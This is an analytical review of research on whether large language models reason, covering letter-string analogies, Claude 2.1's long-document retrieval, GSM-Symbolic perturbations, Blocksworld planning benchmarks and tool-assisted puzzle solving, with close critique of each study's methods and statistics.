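Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the models were failing at counting the letters' positions rather than at the analogy. They gave GPT-4 the same kind of problem with and without the ability to write and run code. It did significantly worse than people without code, but its performance with code was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. GPT-4 used the code only to look up the letters' positions, so it still had to find the rule itself. Nobody had told it to use code this way or mentioned that positions mattered.

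The comparison is flawed, though, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the code. The prompt told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to explain and typically wrote out long reasoning first. Webb and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 for the version without code and 1 for the version with it, and when the version with code declined to answer, they asked again until it did. They gave it only 120 problems, compared with 600 for the other version, so its test could have missed a gap of several points between GPT-4 and people. The improvement may have come from the counting, from the room to reason, or from both. Testing a version that could reason at length but not run code would have helped to separate these.

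The reply is still good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could solve only problems like those it had seen, since GPT-4 solved many with an arbitrary alphabet. Its mistakes also resembled people's, as 46% followed a valid but simpler rule, compared with 39% of the human mistakes Lewis and Mitchell had recorded. The instructions were again unequal, this time in favour of the people, because each of the 196 participants saw instructions and an example problem in the ordinary alphabet, while the prompts for GPT-4 included neither.

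*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also tests whether a model understands the basics of the altered alphabet, a check missing from the original dispute. If a model cannot tell which letter comes next in the list, its failure at the analogy doesn't show whether it can reason by analogy. A model that passes the check may still fail the analogy because of the unfamiliar alphabet, since finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of five letters at intervals of two.

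### One sentence and 71 points

Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, could take in 200,000 tokens at once, or about 500 pages. That month Gregory Kamradt tested whether it could find a single sentence in a document that long. He took a collection of essays about startups, inserted a line recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and asked for the most fun thing to do in that city. Claude often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer, and it scored 27%.

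Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a post from December 2023, reports that the score rose to 98% when the company began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Developers can start a reply this way, but someone typing in a chat window usually cannot. Anthropic's explanation is that it had trained Claude not to answer from a document that doesn't support the answer, which made the model reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place.

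A further test supports the explanation. Anthropic asked about a sentence that really did belong to one of the essays, and Claude answered correctly wherever the essay appeared, with the original prompt. This is a proper control, because it removes the oddness of the sentence and keeps the length of the document. (Anthropic then says that the new prompt improves such answers too, with 90% to 95% accuracy, which is hard to square with a model that was already right everywhere.)

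The added words do more than clarify the question. They tell Claude that a relevant sentence exists, which it had not been assuming, though they don't give the answer or its location. If a document has no relevant sentence, the right reply is that the text doesn't say, but the same opening would push Claude to quote something anyway. Anthropic reports no test on such documents, so the 98% doesn't show that the new prompt makes Claude more reliable overall. It does refute the claim that Claude couldn't find a sentence in a long document. The remaining limit is a tendency not to rely on odd sentences, which is a fault in some uses and an advantage in others.

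### School mathematics with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the questions and not the instructions. Their team at Apple, several of whom later worked on the puzzle study, took 100 questions from GSM8K, turned each into a template, and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. They also made a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems relevant but has no bearing on the answer. Every prompt began with the same eight solved examples. These are some of the scores of the 25 models they tested, all now superseded:

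| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

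Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their evidence was that scores varied between the 50 sets of questions, were usually lower than on the original questions, and fell steeply when an irrelevant clause was added.

The variation is weak evidence. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, its best and worst results over 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79%, and its results differed by a little over 12 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this argument for all the models with published distributions and found that the spread was, if anything, smaller than chance would produce. They also explain that the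 spread grew when Mirzadeh and colleagues added steps to the questions because scores fell, and chance variation increases as a success rate falls from 90% toward 50%, where it is greatest.

Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's drop on the new questions was larger than chance could explain. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results probably come from an error in Apple's table. It lists the same score and spread on the new questions for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version (25.6%), and also for Llama 3 8B and its tuned version (74.6%). Different models would very rarely match so closely, so Gemma 7B's apparent fall from 50% and Llama 3 8B's apparent rise from 61% deserve little weight.

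A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, so the test would usually miss a true fall of five. When Ivanova and colleagues took the largest recent model from each of seven families and tested them together, they found a barely significant decline (p = 0.047).

Changing the numbers in a question can also make it harder. Apple's paper prints an example template based on a question with 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that with ranges closer to the original, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time instead of 82.1%. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole reported drop of 5.9 points. The difference for Llama 3 8B was under one point, and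 both estimates cover a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argued in an appendix that someone who understands a question should solve every copy of it that differs only in the names, so it makes little sense to assign a true reasoner a success rate for each question. They show that Gemma 2 9B fails renamed copies of questions it had solved. They also acknowledge that the overall drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions.

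The renamed copies are better evidence than the spread, since the arithmetic in them is identical. But the standard is very strict, because people also misread a number now and then. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede this but call it extremely rare, though they tested no people. Their results show that these models were unreliable in a way that a careful student isn't, but they don't establish that the models could not reason.

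Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results question by question. Before any correction for testing 20 models at once, eight showed a significant change, and Gemma 7B was not among them. The numbers in Apple's new questions were systematically larger than in the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

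They also rewrote the eight solved examples in four ways, for instance by adding the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution" or by solving the problems in code. For five of the eight models, the effect lost its significance under every rewrite. This is less reassuring for Llama 3 8B, which did much worse with the rewritten prose and often returned no answer, so it had less of a lead to lose on the original questions. The headings helped the small model Gemma 2B, probably because they made it write down each quantity before calculating. The headings supply the same method for the old and new questions, so they cannot have favoured the new ones by giving away answers.

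### A detail that doesn't matter

Ivanova and colleagues did find, however, that all 25 models did significantly worse when an irrelevant clause was added. In Apple's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

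Mirzadeh and colleagues tried replacing the eight examples with eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, so that the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. They also tried eight solved questions that each contained an irrelevant clause. Neither change brought a significant recovery in Llama 3 8B or Phi-3, although some weaker models did much better with versions of the same question. The first change nearly gives the solution away, so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain why these two models failed.

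They also observe that newer models lost more than older ones. This is partly because the older ones had little to lose. Gemma 2B, for example, started at 11%. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones lost less.

Ivanova and colleagues suggested warning models that some of the information might not be relevant, but did not test this. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that on GSM8K-IC, a similar set of school problems with irrelevant sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini both became more accurate when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant content. Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders cannot test the warning on them.

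Such a warning is fair if it appears on every question, with or without a decoy. If it appears only on questions with a decoy, it reveals that the question contains something to ignore, which is a good part of the answer. Putting the warning on ordinary questions would also show whether it makes models discard details they need.

The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes the drop in accuracy to the clauses themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable, and GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered them. Accuracy fell by about as much as in Apple's paper. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, and on those each model lost between zero and two points, a drop small enough to be chance.

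Some of the discarded clauses could change the answer. In one, reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers. The post argues that a sensible reader assumes a detail is in the question for a reason and adjusts the calculation accordingly. This is a plausible explanation for the small kiwis too, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts.

But the filter probably removed too much. It also discarded a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore in a question about this season. Apple's paper has a similar case. o1-preview had to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but the model took off 10% and answered $261.90. This was a mistake, because the word "now" leaves no real ambiguity.

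A filter that keeps only the clauses one language model finds obviously irrelevant will tend to keep those that other models handle easily. Opus 4.6, used as a second reviewer, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The drops were insignificant on Opus 4.6's selection too, but it is also a language model, and one of those tested. Neither Apple's team nor the post reports giving the questions to people. If people also subtracted the small kiwis, the question would be at fault. If they almost never did, the models' losses on the unfiltered set would count against the models.

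The same doubt applies to other versions of the test that researchers have made themselves. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to write a clause that "does not affect the mathematical reasoning" for each of 300 GSM8K questions. Opus 4.6 had similar guidance in the later rerun, and both reviewers rejected most of its clauses, so an instruction like this doesn't guarantee that the answer key is still right.

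Irrelevant material can still mislead recent models outside school mathematics. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. If writing out the steps helped a model notice that a passage was irrelevant, the reasoning models should have lost less accuracy.

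## Could language models plan in Blocksworld?

The standard language models of 2023 and 2024 mostly could not plan in Blocksworld, and no prompt that researchers tried came close to changing that. Reasoning models then solved nearly all of the same problems, and by 2026 the best of them matched specialised planning software on far larger problems. Researchers still disagree about why the early models failed, particularly about whether the wording of the problems was to blame.

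### How a Blocksworld problem works

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks that stand on a table, singly or in stacks. It can pick up a block from the table, put a block on the table, unstack a block from the one beneath it, or stack a block on another. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of that block. A problem gives the starting arrangement and a goal, such as "the orange block is on top of the red block", and the solver must find a list of actions that reaches the goal.

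Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain: the relations that can hold between objects and the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Putting a block down has one precondition, that the hand is holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. A second file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

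This makes plans easy to check. VAL, a widely used checking program, starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time, confirming that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects. A plan of any length passes if every action is legal and the goal is true at the end. As in Apple's puzzle study, a single illegal action fails the whole plan.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, which took two extra actions, and the benchmark counted its plan as a success.

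### What PlanBench found

PlanBench comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. It turns PDDL problems into English sentences, adds the rules and usually one solved example, and translates the model's reply back into PDDL for checking. Its best-known set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 actions to solve. Five blocks can stand in only 501 different arrangements. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically through sequences of actions, solves all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

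Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34.3%. In a preliminary study by the same group, people succeeded 78% of the time. In the first version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-3 and another model of its time and found an average success rate of about 3%.

The group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems and on a disguised set called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but keeps the same rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the results up to September 2024 ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved, using the better of its results with and without a solved example.

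| Model | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

No standard model in the 2024 comparison reached 5% on the disguised problems. o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones when the group tested it a week after its release.

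On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 actions, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%. A constant error rate per action can't explain a drop that steep. Even if every one of the 600 small problems had taken only two actions, its 97.8% success rate on them would mean an error on about 1.1% of actions, and at that rate it would still complete 64% of plans with 40 actions. So either each step was harder in the larger problems, or something else lowered the score. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's reasoning stopped getting longer beyond a certain point, and they suspected a cap on its reasoning tokens, which might have lowered its scores.

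They also gave o1-preview 100 problems whose goals they had made unreachable, to test whether it would recognise that they were impossible. Apple's unsolvable river crossings could have been used to test the same ability. The model recognised the impossibility in 27 cases, returned an empty plan in 19, and wrote a full but incorrect plan in the other 54. It never called a solvable problem impossible when the wording was ordinary, but it did for 11.5% of solvable problems disguised with random strings.

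### The argument that the models were retrieving plans

Kambhampati's group concluded that standard models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", reproducing something similar to plans in their training data without working out what each action does. The main evidence was the gap in the models' performance between ordinary and disguised problems. The disguise doesn't change the rules, and Fast Downward takes the same time on both sets. The group argued that a system working from the rules in its prompt should do about equally well on both.

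The group then tested this more directly by adding to GPT-4's prompt a key that translated the disguised words back into the ordinary ones. Language models are good at translating, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so if it could combine the two abilities, its score on Mystery Blocksworld should have come close to a third. GPT-4 solved 10%.

The result counts against the idea that GPT-4 had a general planning ability hidden only by the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence for retrieval in particular, since translating and planning together is harder than doing either alone. A better control would have had GPT-4 write out the translated problem, then solve it in a separate request. A score near 34% would have shown that the difficulty lay in combining the two tasks.

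Valmeekam and colleagues' evidence for pattern matching is also flawed. They took the problems that an improved version of GPT-3 had solved, replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one, and saw accuracy drop. But a model's successes on a hard test include some lucky ones, so accuracy on problems chosen because the model solved them will fall after almost any change to the prompt. To measure the effect of the example, they would also have had to count the problems that the model had failed at first but solved with the new example.

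The human baseline covers only ordinary Blocksworld. People would probably also do worse if the rules used random strings, and that wouldn't show they had been retrieving plans from memory. Still, the models' drop from 210 solved problems to 26 is striking, because it leaves very little ability that doesn't depend on familiar words.

### Did the prompt make the models misread the problem?

The most specific complaint about the prompt comes from *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), a paper on planning backward from the goal. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar found that GPT-4o often mistook the starting position when it followed the examples in PlanBench's original prompt, which describes the position in separate facts about which blocks are clear, on the table or on top of others. They had the model first summarise the position, in a form like "red on blue; yellow on orange", and then plan, noting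 the new arrangement after each action.

This clarification is fair, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. With the new prompt, GPT-4o solved 33% of 200 problems in one attempt, and 39.5% when it had up to six attempts and had to pick a plan it judged correct. With PlanBench's own prompts, it had solved 28% of the 600 problems when it saw an example and 36% when it didn't. Ren and colleagues didn't run the old prompt alongside the new one, so the exact gain is unknown, but misreading the starting position is unlikely to have been GPT-4o's main problem.

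The notation mattered more, as GPT-4 solved 206 problems in English but only 75 when the prompt gave the same problems in PDDL. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) cites earlier research which found that models plan about as well from PDDL as from English when the prompt includes a few solved examples. GPT-4's low PDDL score therefore probably reflected unfamiliar notation. Kambhampati's group had already allowed for this by reporting the higher English scores.

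A single example could also lower a model's score. Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 problems without one and 284 with one, so testing it only with the example would have understated its score by 15 percentage points. A common remedy is to include more examples. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) describes solved examples in the prompt as the dominant approach and notes that recent generations of models do much better with it. But the models improved over the same period, so this doesn't show how much the examples contributed. The examples may also supply a strategy along with the format, in which case a test with many examples partly measures how well a model learns a method from demonstrations.

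Other kinds of help made a modest difference too. A prompt that required GPT-4 to write down the state of the blocks before and after each action raised its score on ordinary problems from 206 to 214. On the disguised problems, the prompt raised its score from 26 to 54 (9%), so the claim that standard models stayed under 5% holds only for the plainer prompts. Training GPT-3 on solved Blocksworld problems raised its score from 6 to 122 (about 20%).

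### What the disguised problems measure

PlanBench includes a second disguised version of Blocksworld, which uses random strings of letters and digits in place of Mystery Blocksworld's misleading words. This version helps to check the objection that Mystery Blocksworld tests whether a model can resist misleading words rather than whether it can plan. If misleading words were the obstacle, random strings should be easier, but both models tested did worse on them. GPT-4 solved 26 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings. o1-preview solved 317 and 224, although its random-string problems also came in PDDL, which may account for some of the difference. Losing the familiar words seems to have hurt the models' performance more than the misleading words did.

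Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this dependence more carefully. They replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the 40 with ordinary names, 25 with a quarter replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all. Each problem kept the same rules and shortest plan throughout, so only the names can explain the drop. The model always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

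These errors suggest that the model had trouble remembering what each name meant. Asking whether such memory is part of planning is like asking whether counting is part of analogy, as in the dispute over shuffled alphabets. The score with disguised names matters little to someone who wants a model to plan the movement of packages, since they can give the actions sensible names. But it is the more relevant score for testing whether the model can work from any set of rules.

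Reasoning models make up for the missing words by writing longer reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised problem, far more than for an ordinary one. Another model in that comparison, Llama Nemotron, often computed the correct answer but wrote it in a format the evaluation software couldn't read.

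PlanBench's handling of formats wasn't uniform either. It marks a problem as failed if its software can't extract a plan, whereas the first version of the 2023 study left such replies out. The group used GPT-4o-mini to convert o1-preview's plans to PDDL, because o1-preview didn't always follow formatting instructions, while the earlier models had to produce the format themselves. This may have widened the gap between o1-preview and the others, but formatting is unlikely to account for the 211 problems that separate o1-preview from Llama 3.1.

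### The shortest plan or any plan

In Apple's version of the puzzle, the goal is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible, but critics say that its checker accepts any valid plan. PlanBench tests valid planning and optimal planning separately. Its plan generation test accepts any valid plan. In its cost-optimal planning test, the prompt gives each action a cost and requests the plan with the lowest total cost, and the evaluator checks both validity and cost.

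If the critics are right, the mismatch didn't cause Apple's checker to reject correct answers, because the checker demanded less than the prompt did. It could still have hurt the models' results by making them look for a shortest plan, which is fundamentally harder to find than a valid one, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In ordinary Blocksworld, a solver can produce a valid plan by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. A model that tries to use the fewest moves has to reject that method, and it may use up its tokens trying to improve a plan that would already have passed.

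The size of this effect is unknown. DeepSeek-R1 failed at 30 blocks in Apple's test. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, which accepts any valid plan, it solved 19 of the 45 problems, which ranged in size from 5 to 477 blocks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the problems also differ in other ways and the 19 it solved may have been among the smallest. Rerunning Apple's problems but asking for any valid plan would test the effect directly.

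Some newer models find shortest plans, at least when the problem has a regular structure. Bohnet and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro problems in which it had to dig certain goal blocks out of separate towers and stack them. In the shortest plan, each block on top of a goal block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down, and each goal block except the lowest in the new stack takes two more. For three goal blocks that lie under two, one and three other blocks, the shortest plan has 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions.

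Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, a classical planner that looks for a plan quickly but doesn't guarantee the shortest, began to fail or give longer plans at about 25 goal blocks. However, Bohnet and colleagues allowed the classical planners only 60 seconds per problem. The problems also require little search because no tower contains two goal blocks, so the solver can uncover each one in turn without making a choice that lengthens the plan.

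When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. They write that on the simpler problems its successful plans were always the shortest possible. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which show a success rate of about 58% but shortest plans for only 21% of the problems.

### Claims of success that the tests inflated

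Kambhampati's group also questioned claims that language models could plan. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that most of the tests had made planning look easier than it is. They distinguish knowing which actions exist and what they do from arranging some of them in an order in which no action blocks or undoes another. Language models have an advantage in the first because they are trained on so much text. Wedding plans and recipes, which people often cited as evidence that the models could plan, mostly test that knowledge.

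The marking was often lenient too. If a prompt doesn't define the available actions, no program can execute the plan, and human readers tend to accept a plan that sounds plausible. A wedding plan that sends out the invitations before anyone has booked a venue can seem fine to a reader, but VAL would reject a Blocksworld plan with the equivalent mistake.

In other studies, a person read the model's plan, pointed out a flaw and asked for another version until the plan worked. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. The person who spots the errors may be doing much of the planning. The group didn't rerun these studies or count how many had each fault, so "most" is their judgement. Their objection to the method is still sound, and it casts doubt on reported successes just as the objections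 to output limits and impossible puzzles cast doubt on reported failures.

### Where planning stands

Corrêa and colleagues designed their evaluation to avoid most of these problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. The domains include Blocksworld, elevator scheduling and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Each model got the rules and the problem in PDDL, along with solved examples from two other domains, and had one attempt, without tools. VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

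The 2026 revision of the paper gives these numbers of solved tasks:

| System | All 360 tasks | All 360, disguised | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
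| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for finding good plans without having to prove them optimal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but with one attempt at each task, that difference could be chance. It is safer to describe the two as about equal overall, with different strengths. Gemini did much better at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 to 23) and collecting spanners (45 to 30), and much worse at coordinating planetary rovers (16 to 31).

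These tasks are far harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's standard set stops at 5 blocks and 16 actions, while these tasks have up to 477 blocks. In the elevator domain, GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 actions. The models also had no Blocksworld example in their prompts to work from.

The models still solve fewer tasks when the tasks are disguised, but the drop is much smaller than in 2023. The number of tasks solved fell by about a quarter for GPT-5 and by less than 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for longer on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which may explain part of its drop.

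The model's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but this didn't noticeably protect its score. It solved 104 ordinary tasks and 97 disguised ones in those four domains, compared with 141 and 134 in the four it never recognised, a loss of seven tasks in each group.

Classical planners still have large advantages. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Some can also guarantee that a plan is the shortest possible, which no language model can. o1-preview was already expensive, at about $42 per 100 PlanBench problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

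### How much of the early limit was real

Most of GPT-4's shortfall in Blocksworld was a real limit of the model. Its score on ordinary Blocksworld ranged from 12.5% to 35.6% depending on the prompt, so a poorly chosen prompt could have hidden almost two thirds of the ability it showed with the best one. But Kambhampati's group reported 34.3%, which is near the top of that range and still more than 40 points below the human baseline. Later attempts to improve the prompt closed only a few points of such a gap. o1-preview then solved nearly all of the same 600 problems with no solved example in its prompt. It may have coped better with an awkward prompt because it was a stronger model, but GPT-4o still failed two thirds of the problems after Ren and colleagues had removed much of the awkwardness.

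GPT-4 solved about 10% of the disguised problems with either the translation key or the written state notes, so prompting explains even less of the failure there. o1-preview solved about half of these problems, and the models of 2026 solve most of the rest.

The retrieval explanation has held up less well than the scores. It may be roughly right about GPT-4. But developers made reasoning models by training language models further, and a system that could only recall plans would be unlikely to solve 231 newly generated tasks with random strings for names. In 2024 Kambhampati's group treated o1 as a new kind of model, so this evidence doesn't refute their claim about the older kind, but "LLMs can't plan" was soon wrong as a claim about language models in general.

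Some 2026 papers still repeat that reading. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) write that standard models "fail reliably on instances beyond a few blocks", citing studies from 2023 and 2024. Debnath and colleagues open their October 2026 paper by stating that language models "perform poorly on classical planning". In their own experiment, they used Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model that is not a reasoning model.

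## If a model succeeds only with code or other tools, was the limit real?

Yes, but it was narrower than many readers of Apple's study assumed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could not reliably write out the moves for nine disks, yet both could write a short program that produces them. They had the method but could not reliably carry it out in text. Most parties to the dispute accept both facts but disagree about whether carrying out a procedure is part of reasoning, and whether to judge a model alone or with its tools.

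### Asking for a program instead of a list

Lawsen also described a test that avoids long answers. He asked models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, five times what Claude could write in one reply. He reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the function with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, and concludes that their reasoning was intact. He says he couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result, and he gives no counts. Apple had tested only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

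The result is easy to believe, but it doesn't depend on the number of disks. The usual program calls itself to handle each smaller stack, so the same few lines work for any number. A model that can write the program for three disks can therefore write it for 15.

Lawsen's result therefore shows that the models know the method, not that they can succeed far beyond the point where Apple's models collapsed. Apple's researchers agree that the models know it, and write that standard solutions to their puzzles probably appear in the training data.

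### Who runs the program

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, reran all four of Apple's puzzles with tools. They tested two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and the reasoning version of each. Each model tried six puzzle sizes from 3 to 13, five times each, in four set-ups:

- With no tool, the model wrote out the moves.
- With Python, the model wrote a program and the computer ran it.
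- With simulated code, the model wrote a program and then worked through it itself, in text.
- With a scratchpad, the model could spread its answer over as many as five replies and pass notes from one to the next.

The table shows how many of the 30 runs each model solved without a tool and then with Python.

| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 12, then 30 | 15, then 30 | 6, then 30 | 6, then 30 |
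| Checker Jumping | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| River Crossing | 0, then 0 | 1, then 24 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Blocks World | 7, then 6 | 9, then 30 | 5, then 12 | 10, then 30 |

The Hanoi results separate knowing the method from carrying it out. At 9, 11 and 13 disks, the four models solved all 60 runs with Python and none of the 60 with simulated code. They wrote a program in both set-ups, so the computer's contribution was to execute it. The prompts also differed, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from that. The scratchpad didn't rescue any of these runs either, which is further evidence that the output limit was not the main obstacle. (At 13 disks, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't have finished even with the scratchpad, because five replies of 8,000 tokens hold only half of the list.)

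This result supports the finding by Shojaee and colleagues that a model given the algorithm still can't follow it for hundreds of steps. It also supports the critics, because the models wrote the correct algorithm every time.

Checker Jumping was the one puzzle where tools did not help. No model solved it in any set-up at any size, in 480 attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools, but this is doubtful. With three checkers a side there are only 140 ways to arrange the board, so a simple search program would find the solution at once, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote working programs for the other three puzzles. A faulty grader or a mismatch in the answer format would also produce zeros throughout. Running a known correct solution through the grader would distinguish a real failure from a broken test.

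The River Crossing figures have the opposite problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle in four out of five runs at every size tested up to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across. Sixteen of R1's 24 successes are therefore impossible under the stated rules, so either the boat was bigger than they say or the grader accepted illegal crossings. If the grader was at fault, the other eight successes, on solvable puzzles, are doubtful too.

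With Python, the Blocks World scores were also the same at all six sizes. DeepSeek-V3 solved one run in five, and Qwen 3 solved two in five. Separate attempts at each size would almost certainly give more varied scores, so each program probably worked at every size or at none. If so, a larger puzzle is no harder when the answer is a program, as in Lawsen's test, and the 30 runs provide much less information than 30 separate attempts would.

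Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently beat ordinary ones when both have tools. In their data, this holds clearly only for Blocks World, where both reasoning models solved every run with Python, while on Hanoi all four models tied.

### The puzzle that a model called impossible

Khan and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study failed at execution, not at reasoning, because the test gave them no tools to carry out a solution. They call this the "agentic gap". Their evidence comes from the River Crossing puzzle. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved only the simplest versions. It failed on five pairs with a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When they could write and run Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved the five-pair puzzle.

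Both models typically did this with a breadth-first search, which tries every legal crossing from the opening position, then every legal crossing from each resulting position, until it reaches the goal. For ten people, there are at most 2,048 positions to examine. A model has to express the rule about actors and agents correctly to write this program, so the result shows that o4-mini could state the rule even though it couldn't find eleven legal crossings by hand.

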